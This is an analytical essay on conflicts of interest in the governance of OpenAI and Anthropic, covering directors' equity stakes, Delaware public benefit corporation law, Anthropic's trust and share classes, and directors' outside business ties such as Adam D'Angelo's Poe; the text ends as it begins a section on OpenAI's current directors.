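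According to *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023), Altman chose not to take a stake so that a majority of directors would remain independent of the company. This confuses being independent with being disinterested. Going without shares could at best make an employee like Altman disinterested in a vote on payouts, and even then he would have professional reasons to keep investors and staff happy.

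Altman called the Y Combinator interest "immaterial" in 2023. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Musk's lawyer challenged Altman for telling a Senate committee three years earlier that he had no equity, without mentioning the interest. Altman confirmed the interest in court, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI. OpenAI has not published the size of the interest, but even 0.001% of the company would have been worth $8.5 million at the $850 billion valuation that WIRED cited during the trial.

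In September 2024, as OpenAI prepared to restructure, news broke that it was considering giving Altman 7% of the company, worth $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation then under discussion. Altman told a staff meeting that there were no current plans for this. *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes the board's chair, Bret Taylor, who confirmed that the directors had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would help the company and its mission, but said they had not discussed specific figures or made any decision. At the staff meeting, Altman and the finance chief also said that investors were worried about his lack of a stake.

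Altman still had no direct equity in October 2026, a year after the restructuring. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reported that he now regards turning down shares as a mistake. He called it a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think about money that way. Going without equity can reduce trust because people who can't see an ordinary financial motive may suspect a hidden one. Altman's investments in other companies have given them possible motives to point to.

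### What directors may own since the restructuring

The restructuring replaced the old company with OpenAI Group in October 2025. In May of that year, Not For Private Gain (2025) had warned the attorneys general of California and Delaware that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the commitment to a majority-independent board would survive. Paragraph 15 of the California memorandum preserves that commitment but does not include the 2019 limits on directors with stakes.

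The memorandum does not expressly ban directors from owning shares in OpenAI Group, limit how many directors may own them, or require those who do to sit out a vote. Under paragraph 15, the Group's board could still treat a large shareholding as disqualifying, but only for the directors it needs for an independent majority. The conflict-of-interest policies that the memorandum requires could contain a stricter rule, but it doesn't specify what they must include about shares.

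OpenAI has not disclosed whether it pays the Group's directors in shares, in cash or at all. Its current structure page lists the main owners as the Foundation, Microsoft, and a remaining group of investors and current and former employees, but doesn't give any director's holding. The page no longer says that independent directors hold no equity, though this doesn't show that they now own shares. If the company goes public, federal rules will require its prospectus to show what each director owns and how the company pays them.

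The memorandum doesn't prevent OpenAI from granting Altman equity. Under the 2019 rule, a grant would have used up one of the limited number of board seats open to directors with a stake and taken away his vote on payouts. Now it wouldn't change the number of independent directors, because he already isn't counted as one. OpenAI has announced neither a grant nor a policy against one. If it revived the 7% proposal at a valuation of $850 billion, the stake would be worth $59.5 billion.

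The restructuring added a different protection. Under paragraph 8, OpenAI Group's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted this among the most important concessions that the attorneys general won. Anyone with a list of shareholders can check a rule like the 2019 one, which limited who could vote. Because paragraph 8 limits what directors may consider, an outsider would need evidence of their reasons to check it, and a director may sincerely believe that the profitable choice is also the safe one. Not For Private Gain has asked the attorneys general to require written records of how the safety committee reaches its important decisions, which they could then check.

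Former insiders have had little success enforcing rules of this kind. Musk and Zilis, both former directors, asked a federal court to stop transactions in which OpenAI's directors had a material financial interest. Fortune reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed the complaint because neither was still involved in OpenAI and they therefore lacked standing. The attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcement.

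### When Delaware law treats shares as a conflict

Delaware corporate law is much less strict about directors owning shares than OpenAI was in 2019. Section 365 requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance profit against the public's interests. It protects a director's decision on that balance if the decision is informed, disinterested, and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgement would approve it.

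The requirement that directors be "disinterested" caused a problem because most companies expect their directors to own shares, and a director with shares gains whenever the board puts profit ahead of the public benefit. A shareholder could therefore have argued that nearly every director of a PBC was interested in nearly every such decision and didn't qualify for the protection.

In 2020 Delaware's legislature ruled out that argument with section 365(c). A director who owns shares in a PBC, or has some other interest in them, does not for that reason alone have a conflict when balancing the company's competing interests, unless the same holding would create a conflict at an ordinary company.

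The exception covers cases where a director's shares give her different interests from other shareholders. Suppose a buyer offers $100 million for a company, and a director owns some of its preferred shares, whose holders collectively get the first $100 million from any sale and nothing more. If the company declines, it has a 30% chance of being worth $500 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. Waiting is worth an average of $150 million to all shareholders combined, but the preferred shareholders would get $100 million from selling now and an average of only $30 million from waiting. The director has a conflict whether or not the company is a PBC. OpenAI says all of the Group's owners now hold the same type of stock, which makes this conflict less likely there.

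Section 365(c) also provides that if directors with no conflict of interest get the balance wrong, their failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the company's charter says so. Charters can excuse carelessness but not disloyalty, so these directors usually avoid paying damages. The provision matters less in practice because shareholders hardly ever sue over the balance. Not For Private Gain's letter of May 2025 noted that no reported case had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit in the decade or so since the law passed.

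The provision makes sense as a way to protect directors from shareholders, who can't easily complain that a director shares their interest in profit. But it doesn't address the public's complaint that a director who owns a stake has that interest.

Section 365(c) may also protect directors less at OpenAI than at other PBCs. It covers decisions about the balance, but under paragraph 8 the Group's directors are not to balance anything when they deal with safety. A lawyer could argue that section 365(c) does not apply to those decisions and that a director with a large shareholding has an ordinary conflict. No court appears to have ruled on this. The Foundation is a nonprofit, not a PBC, so the provision doesn't cover members of the SSC when they decide whether to halt a release. If one of them owned shares in the Group, the usual duty of loyalty to a charity would apply, which gives shares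 no special treatment.

### Whether barring equity would work

The case for keeping shares away from directors rests on four premises:

1. The board will sometimes have to choose between investors' returns and the mission.
2. A director with a stake has a personal reason to choose the returns.
3. Without the stake, she would have no comparable reason to do so.
4. The board would not lose anything more important by excluding people with stakes.

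OpenAI's leaders largely accept that returns and the mission could conflict. Altman told Vanity Fair that he considers them compatible, but that the mission takes priority if they are ever in tension, and that OpenAI would grow its revenue more slowly than it could. Paragraph 8 would be pointless if the two never conflicted. How often they do is less certain, but if conflicts are rare, it may be enough to bar directors who hold a stake from voting when one arises, as the 2019 rule did, and let them take part in everything else.

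A very large stake clearly gives a director a reason to favour profit. A safety measure that took 5% off OpenAI's value would cost Brockman $1.5 billion. The usual defence of shares is that they tie directors to the company's long-term value. This defence is stronger if directors can't sell for years, since otherwise they could profit from a rushed release and sell before anything went wrong. Even then, they would not bear the harm to people outside the company.

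Owning shares doesn't determine how directors vote. In 2023, Sutskever and Brockman both held stakes in OpenAI but took opposite sides over Altman's dismissal. Sutskever backed it even though it put the value of his stake at risk, and Brockman resigned the same day. This suggests that convictions and personal loyalties can outweigh money, though one episode involving two men can't show that money has no influence.

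The third premise is the weakest. A director without shares can still run a business that depends on OpenAI, or value her seat on one of the most prominent boards. When asked whether he does the job for power, Altman said this "would be closer to true" than money, and that he wants the most interesting and impactful job in the world. A ban on equity doesn't remove these motives, which may also favour growth, since a bigger company gives its leaders more influence.

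The Foundation also has an interest in growth. Its 26% of OpenAI Group was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it received a warrant, a right to extra shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain's statement warned that the warrant could lead the nonprofit to favour speed when caution would serve the public better, and could bias the SSC's decisions on releasing models. Even a director with no personal stake might approve a risky release because the proceeds would pay for medical research.

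In 2019, a complete ban on directors owning stakes would have forced Brockman and Sutskever to choose between their stakes and their board seats. They understood the technology better than most outsiders could, and outside directors tend to do worse at companies that are hard for outsiders to understand. The 2019 rule let the board keep their knowledge while excluding their votes when money was at issue. That seems better than a ban, as long as someone other than the directors with stakes decides when the rule applies.

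### Pressure from employees and suppliers

Directors who own no shares still have to deal with people who own many. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that this is the real weakness of the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how listed companies lose their social purpose. A bidder might offer a high price for a company, planning to raise its profits by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for the pollution and sells. Boards know this, so they let their companies pollute first to keep the bidder away. Hart and Zingales call this process "amoral drift". The obvious protection is to take power away from shareholders.

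OpenAI and Anthropic did that, but they also paid employees and technology suppliers with stakes in future profits. The article calls such people and companies "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder does. An ordinary shareholder who disagrees with the board can only sell or sue, but superstakeholders can cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or computing power.

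The article interprets the events of November 2023 this way. OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell some of their equity in a deal that eventually closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. After the board dismissed Altman, outside investors began to pull out of the deal and considered writing their holdings down to zero. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, Microsoft promised them all jobs, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft's servers. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but if they stood firm they risked having no company left to govern, and barring directors from owning shares would not have helped them.

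This account is plausible, but the article describes parts of it as speculation. Employees had other reasons to object. Many admired Altman, and the board gave them hardly any explanation for removing him. Even if they had been paid only in cash, they could have threatened to resign, because other AI companies were eager to hire them. Valuable shares normally make people less willing to leave. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible, so a supplier's support may have mattered as much as the employees' stakes.

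The amounts at stake have grown since then. Newser's *OpenAI Showers Workers With Record $1.5M Stock Packages* (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal analysis that put OpenAI's average stock pay at $1.5 million per employee, across a workforce of about 4,000. That was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public.

The article considers tying employees' shares to safety, so that they would receive fewer if the company had accidents, but describes two difficulties. Safety is hard to measure, so whoever measured it would have great influence over pay, and a board that had already drifted from its mission would be a poor choice for the task. Such awards also usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. Another proposal is to pay staff in cash borrowed on terms that penalise the company for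 abandoning its mission, but few lenders may want such terms. At the average the Journal calculated, OpenAI would need about $6 billion a year to replace its employees' stock pay with cash, nearly half its 2025 revenue.

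## Anthropic's trustees without a financial interest

OpenAI's 2019 rule barred directors who owned a stake from voting when money and the mission might conflict. Anthropic lets directors own shares and vote, but it bans ownership among the trustees of its five-seat Long-Term Benefit Trust, who elect most of the board. According to Anthropic, the trustees hold no equity, take no share of the profits, and are paid only for their time and service.

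Anthropic explained in 2023 that directors have good reason to put shareholders first, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) doesn't make its directors answerable to anyone else, so it created the trust, a shareholder that can vote but has no financial stake. It expected the trust to stay out of ordinary business and concentrate on extreme events, for instance by making sure that the company's leaders test future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

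### Five classes of share

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes five classes of stock. The table combines terms from the prospectus with details from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holders | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total while Class F exists |
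| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The trust, which has the only share | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which has the only share | None | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other three directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

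The trust's four directors and the other three are elected in separate votes. The founders' Class F share gives them 50.1% of the vote on the other three, where the trust has no vote, but they can't use it to outvote the trust on its four. Public investors can't decide either election unless a majority of the founders fail to agree on how to use the Class F share, in which case its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders.

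The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been left at Anthropic for a period of 90 days. Until then, its voting power stays the same no matter how many founders remain. If three remain, any two of them could cast 50.1% of the votes, and those two could be Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president.

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, so each founder has roughly 1.4%, which would be worth about $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they could give away 98% and keep their say over the Class F share. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Dario Amodei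 also votes the shares of two charities under agreements that the charities cannot revoke. Giving shares away therefore reduces a founder's financial interest without reducing their power. A founder may still want the shares to rise so that their charities receive more.

The trust's power is narrower than its four seats might suggest. It has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so it acts mainly by choosing and advising directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions, but Anthropic's 2023 account mentions only a right to advance notice of certain actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*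 (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. If notice is all the trust gets, it can stop an action only by persuading or replacing directors.

### Who sits on the board

The seats stood as follows in October 2026, shortly before the listing.

| Director | Position | Elected by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President, co-founder and chair of the board | Common shareholders |
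| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at Spark Capital, a venture firm that invested in Anthropic | Preferred shareholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix; lead independent director | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | The trust, by inference |
| Vacant | Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026 | The trust's to fill |

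Since the listing, the founders' Class F share has controlled future elections for the first three seats, including Razavi's. Anthropic did not announce who had elected Liddell when he joined, but loops inferred by elimination that the trust had. In a statement on 14 April 2026, quoted by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, Anthropic said that Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's appointees a majority, which is true only if Liddell was one of them.

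That majority ended in less than seven weeks, when Kreps's departure left three directors elected by the trust and three by other shareholders. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie between the two groups unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have ended the even split by filling the seat, as loops urged.

The ban on trustees holding equity does not apply to the directors they elect. Anthropic's 2023 statement listed payment in shares among the ordinary features of company law and practice that push directors to put shareholders first. Any shares that Hastings, Liddell or Narasimhan received for their service would push them in the same direction, although the trustees who could remove them would have no financial interest in the company.

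Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, could count as independent even if Novartis were a large customer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nasdaq's 5% limit would be $840 million on that quarter's revenue alone, so Novartis could spend that much on Anthropic's models in a year without automatically disqualifying him.

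### The controlled-company exemption

Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from its requirements for a majority of independent directors and fully independent oversight of pay and nominations, but the exemption doesn't cover the audit committee. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and it uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

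She could not hold the equivalent post at OpenAI Group, because the California memorandum reserves it for independent directors. Her role probably has little effect on Anthropic's elections, since the trust elects four directors whatever the committee recommends and the founders already control the vote for the rest. But such committees often also review directors' outside interests. If Anthropic's does, an executive with a very large shareholding helps to judge her colleagues' conflicts of interest.

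Anthropic's safety and risk committee, by contrast, had no executives in October. Its members were Narasimhan and Liddell.

The usual argument for the exemption is that an owner with most of the votes has enough money at stake to watch the managers closely, so shareholders need less protection from independent directors. The argument doesn't fit Anthropic's trust, whose members lose nothing if the managers waste money. It may fit the founders better, but two of them are the managers who would need to be watched.

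### What "financially disinterested" covers

Anthropic describes the trust in its prospectus as "an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". The binding terms are in the trust agreement. Days before the filing, Bilanz was still criticising the company for keeping them secret, and Anthropic then filed the agreement as an exhibit. The company's public summaries of the rule mention equity, profits and pay. They don't mention a trustee's relatives, a trustee's employer, or donations, and the current trustees' careers show why each could matter:

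- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, is a fellow at the Brookings Institution, another think tank. He joined in July 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs is an astrophysicist at Harvard. He joined in October 2026.

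The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

All four trustees work for institutions that accept donations, and Anthropic's wealth is about to produce many. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the company has put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which will give money to philanthropic organisations. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the fund would have $75 billion, and the founders' pledges would add about $119 billion. If some of this money went to a trustee's employer, the trustee would still own no shares and receive no profits, but he would have a reason to stay on good terms with the donors, and his employer might gain more if the share price rose. Gifts to Stanford raised the same kind of doubt about the two professors in the Oracle case.

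A trustee whose spouse worked at Anthropic might indirectly have a larger financial interest in the company than most shareholders do. But a total ban on indirect ownership would be hard to follow now that Anthropic is listed, because a trustee with an ordinary index fund may come to own a tiny part of it. A workable definition would need to count the spouse's shares and ignore the index fund. OpenAI's 2019 rule did not define a stake, which left the same question open.

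### Who chooses the trustees

After a year-long search, Anthropic's board chose Shah, Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson as the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees in consultation with the company. Only Shah remains from the original group.

This procedure gives the company several ways to influence the people meant to check it. Its leaders helped pick the first trustees, who then picked others, perhaps people much like themselves. The company can comment on every candidate. Trustees serve one-year terms, so one who annoys colleagues can be gone within months. The same can happen to a trustee who annoys management, if the other trustees value good relations with it. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, quoted by Stokel-Walker, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

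Trustees can also go to work for the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He held no equity in Anthropic as a trustee, but a ban on owning equity now doesn't cover the prospect of a well-paid job later. His move doesn't show that he favoured the company while he was a trustee, but his former colleagues now know such jobs are possible. The exchanges' three-year rule prevents recent employees from counting as independent directors, but it doesn't prevent directors from becoming employees. A waiting period before trustees could join Anthropic would reduce the temptation, though it might also put off good candidates.

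One argument for the procedure is that the alternatives have problems of their own. Investors would probably choose trustees who cared about returns. A government could choose them for political reasons, and it is also a customer and regulator of AI companies. The founders know what the trust is supposed to protect, and Frazier acknowledged that their part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission. Consultation also gives the trustees a chance to learn whether a candidate can understand the technology and work with the people who have the information.

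The founders' role in 2023 seems the smaller problem, since somebody had to choose the first trustees and four of those five have left. The company's continuing role is harder to defend, because the trustees could ask it for facts about a candidate without letting it comment on whether they should appoint her. How much this matters depends on whether "consultation" amounts to a veto in practice, and Anthropic hasn't explained in its announcements what consultation involves.

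### How others can overrule the trust

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) warns that a body with no money at stake might also do harm, using the example of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left the brand's social mission to a board that Unilever did not control. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board members could do as they liked, whatever the damage to Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". Fried and Reiter argue that the board members hurt investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

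Anthropic's design included a protection against this from the start. Its 2023 statement described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and think Anthropic adopted it because of the danger of bad guardians.

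The same provision worries people who want the trust to be strong. The online essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. It also cited lawyers who had worked on the design as saying that the company and groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. People who wanted higher profits could therefore sue the trustees, while members of the public had no comparable right.

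The stock market listing has changed who is likely to have the necessary votes. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which they lose if they join a competitor, as Rijo notes. Amazon and Google mostly hold shares without votes, so large outside investors seem less likely to abolish the trust than its early critics feared. Insiders are the greater danger. Anthropic's employees could use their votes to help reverse a decision by the trustees, without threatening to leave as OpenAI's employees did when they helped reverse their board's decision in November 2023.

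Founders and employees may use this power well. Many of them joined Anthropic because they worried about AI's dangers, and they know more about its models than an economist or a health executive does. But they own shares, and the trust exists because Anthropic did not want to leave such decisions entirely to shareholders. An override would be easier to justify if it also needed approval from an outside party with no shares, such as a court.

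Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left and the Class F share has expired. The board would then also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL, which would make it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the directors quickly. The prospectus also provides for the end of the trust's special share, after which directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

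### Who can vote against the money

Suppose Anthropic's board had to decide whether to give up 5% of the company's value for its mission. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, this would cost shareholders $75 billion, including about $1.1 billion for each of the Amodeis. Under OpenAI's 2019 rule, both would have had to leave the vote to directors without stakes if someone recognised the conflict. At Anthropic, both can vote. In October, they and Razavi could have tied with the trust's three directors on the board, and Dario Amodei could have broken the tie. Under Delaware's rule for PBCs, his shares alone would probably not have counted as a conflict of interest.

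With the trust's fourth seat filled, its appointees could win a vote four to three if they all agreed, whether or not they owned shares. The trustees, the only people in the structure required to have no financial interest, would not vote. They could remove directors who repeatedly put profit first, and unlike OpenAI's directors without stakes, they could act without anyone declaring a conflict. But to affect a particular decision, they would have to learn of it in time and find directors willing to vote the other way.

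## Directors who run competing or customer businesses

A director who owns no shares in an AI developer can still profit from its decisions if she runs another business that buys from it, sells to it or competes with it. OpenAI's 2019 rule on directors' stakes did not mention such businesses. The stock exchanges' limits apply to payments between the two companies, so they do not cover a rival that pays the developer nothing.

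| Outside tie | What the director could gain | What she could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor | More sales if the developer delays a product, raises its prices or stays out of a market | Launch dates, prices, the abilities of unreleased models |
| Customer | Lower prices, earlier access to models, better contract terms | Coming price changes, and what rival customers are buying |
| Supplier or investor | Orders from the developer, or a rise in the value of an investment | How much computing power the developer will need and what it will pay |
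| Family or public office | Money for a relative; an official may gain nothing but owes loyalty to the government | Secrets that could pass between spouses, or between a company and its regulator |

A director's business can be both a customer and a competitor of the developer. Many AI start-ups, for example, buy a developer's models and use them to build products that compete with the developer's.

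### Opportunities, secrets and shared directors

The duty of loyalty forbids directors from taking for themselves a business opportunity that belongs to the company. In the leading Delaware case, from 1939, the president of Loft, a sweet manufacturer, had acquired the Pepsi-Cola business for himself and built it up with Loft's money and staff. The court made him hand over his Pepsi-Cola shares to Loft. Judges ask whether the company could afford the opportunity, whether it fell within the company's line of business, whether the company had some claim to it, and whether taking it conflicted with the director's duties.

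A director who first offers a business opportunity to the board and is turned down can usually take it. Since 2000, Delaware has also let companies give up their claim to whole categories of opportunity in advance. Venture investors often ask for this, because they back many start-ups in the same field.

Directors must also keep the company's secrets and may not use them for their own benefit. This is difficult for a director who runs a similar business. If she hears at a board meeting that the developer will halve its prices in March, she will still know it when her own firm sets its budget in February, even if she honestly tries to ignore it.

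For competitors there is a stricter rule. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law from 1914, bars the same person from serving as a director or senior officer of two competing corporations. Recusal is no defence. Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, wrote that the ban applies only between listed companies, but the statute's tests concern size and sales. In 2026 it applies if each company has more than about $54 million in capital, surplus and undivided profits, unless the competing sales are small. They count as small in any of these cases:

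- either company's competing sales are below about $5.4 million a year;
- either company's competing sales are below 2% of its total sales;
- each company's competing sales are below 4% of its total sales.

Section 8 counts sales from the last full financial year. A director whose two posts were lawful when she took them has a year to leave one if the companies later outgrow the exceptions, so a start-up can be a serious rival for some time before the law affects its directors. Section 8 doesn't cover customers, suppliers or spouses. It would clearly stop anyone from sitting on the boards of both OpenAI Group and Anthropic, which sell similar products worth billions of dollars a year.

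### Adam D'Angelo and Poe

Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer website Quora. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* dates his arrival on OpenAI's board to April 2018, when OpenAI was a research nonprofit with no products for sale. In a 2023 interview with Semafor, he said the seat appealed to him partly because it would let him "keep tabs on the world of AI".

Quora started building a chatbot platform called Poe in August 2022. According to VentureBeat, Poe gave users a single interface to competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2. Users paid Quora for a subscription, and Quora paid the developers whose models they used. From April 2023 outsiders could build chatbots on Poe, and that autumn Quora introduced a way to pay them.

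Quora was thus a customer of OpenAI, and it benefited when OpenAI's models were good and cheap. It also competed with OpenAI for subscribers. OpenAI began selling a ChatGPT subscription for $20 a month in February 2023, and Poe's cost $19.99 in 2024, according to Best of AI's summary of an interview with D'Angelo. If a user dropped ChatGPT for Poe, OpenAI lost $20 a month and got back only what Quora paid to use OpenAI's models. On 6 November 2023 OpenAI also entered the newest part of Poe's business by announcing customised chatbots that outsiders could build and a store that would later pay their makers.

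D'Angelo saw more room for collaboration with OpenAI than for competition. He compared Poe to a web browser and expected many successful models, not one winner. But a business like Poe needs several good models to offer, and needs developers to sell their best ones to outsiders instead of keeping them for their own apps. An OpenAI director might have to vote on whether OpenAI sells its best models this way.

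It is doubtful that D'Angelo took an opportunity that belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI had no consumer chatbot in August 2022, and he told Semafor that AI laboratories often lacked the skills to build one. He said Quora got its idea from using the models as a customer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that month, but no public evidence shows that he knew this or that it influenced Quora. He may have learned less as a director than one would expect, since Toner, a fellow director, said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

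Section 8 may not have applied either, because Poe's sales may have been too low. At $19.99 a month, Poe would need almost 23,000 subscribers for a full year to exceed the current $5.4 million limit, and it had no sales in the financial year before its launch.

### Whether Poe influenced the vote in November 2023

D'Angelo was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, along with Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever. The board had six members, so his vote was essential if OpenAI's bylaws required a majority of all directors in office. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that D'Angelo was probably the director who asked him to write a memo about Altman's conduct.

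The dismissal came eleven days after OpenAI announced its chatbot store. A theory that D'Angelo's conflict had caused the dismissal became "wildly popular" on X, the AI critic Gary Marcus later recalled. Little supports the theory beyond a motive and the timing.

Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, well before the store existed. In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty, and Transformer's *Book Review* says that two books published in 2025 also point to his conduct. None of the other three voters had a stake in Poe. Dismissing Altman would not obviously have helped Quora, since his successor could have kept the store and the crisis threatened one of Quora's main suppliers.

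The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between him and the board, not from concerns about safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, told reporters the review had concluded that the previous board "acted in good faith", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The summary doesn't mention Quora, and OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't tell how closely WilmerHale examined the conflict. D'Angelo may also have had mixed motives that no document would reveal. On the available evidence, though, Poe probably did not cause the dismissal.

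D'Angelo's conflict of interest still did damage. The board gave the public almost no explanation for dismissing Altman, so people could suspect that D'Angelo's other job had motivated the decision. A director without such a business would have been harder to attack.

D'Angelo was nevertheless the only one of the four to keep his seat. When the new board took over, Altman (2023) defended him, writing that D'Angelo had always been open about the potential conflict, had recused himself "when appropriate" and had offered to leave, and that OpenAI found it helpful to have a customer on the board. This is fairly strong evidence that D'Angelo disclosed his interest, because he had just voted to dismiss Altman. But Altman also needed to make peace with him, and did not say which decisions D'Angelo had recused himself from. Keeping D'Angelo gave the new board one member who had heard the case against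 Altman at first hand.

### Directors who left, and one who promised to recuse

Other OpenAI directors with outside ties gave up their seats. Holden Karnofsky joined the board in 2017, when the grant-maker he ran, Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million. He resigned in the autumn of 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. His conflict came from her founder's stake in a competitor rather than from a business of his own.

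Resignation was the only adequate remedy for Karnofsky's conflict of interest, and it came late, since Anthropic had announced itself publicly in May 2021. If he had stayed on OpenAI's board, he could have ended up negotiating a merger with his wife, Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled in testimony that OpenAI's directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei, about merging the two companies on the weekend after Altman's dismissal.

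A conflict of interest may also be given as a polite reason for a departure that had other causes. When Elon Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI said this would avoid a future conflict as his carmaker, Tesla, did more work on AI. Loeber notes that journalists later reported that Musk had tried to take charge of OpenAI and been refused. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's prospects, according to Quartz (2026). The conflict was real in any case, because Tesla was developing its own AI.

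After Musk left, Shivon Zilis, a director until March 2023, kept him informed of OpenAI's decisions, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). She is the mother of four of his children. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports that she testified they had agreed to keep his paternity confidential. She told Altman and Greg Brockman in July 2022, after a news outlet said it was about to publish the story, and she remained on the board. A board can't manage ties it doesn't know about, and directors may have understandable personal reasons not to disclose them.

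Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, announced his resignation from OpenAI's board in March 2023. He wanted to invest in companies that used OpenAI's technology, and he had co-founded Inflection AI, which made a rival chatbot. A reader commenting on Loeber's timeline cites a news report that Altman forced him out. If so, the chief executive used a genuine conflict of interest to remove a director who oversaw him. Loeber argues that D'Angelo had a more direct conflict than Hoffman and should have resigned when he began working on Poe.

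Bret Taylor is the clearest example of a director who relies on recusal. Less than three months after becoming OpenAI's chair, he launched Sierra, a start-up that builds customer-service chatbots for businesses, with $110 million in funding. In *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he'll recuse himself* (Robison, 2024), he said that Sierra was a customer of OpenAI, not a direct competitor, and that he would step aside "whenever there is a potential for overlap".

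That was a reasonable position in early 2024, when the two companies sold different things. But in October 2025 OpenAI released AgentKit, a set of tools businesses can use to build AI agents, including ones that answer customers. The more OpenAI sells to businesses, the more often Taylor should recuse himself. Recusal is a bigger loss to the board when the director is its chair, who leads its discussions and helps set its agenda.

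### The outside ties of OpenAI's current directors

Six of the ten non-executive directors on the Foundation's board run or helped found companies that buy from OpenAI, sell to AI developers or invest in what those developers need.

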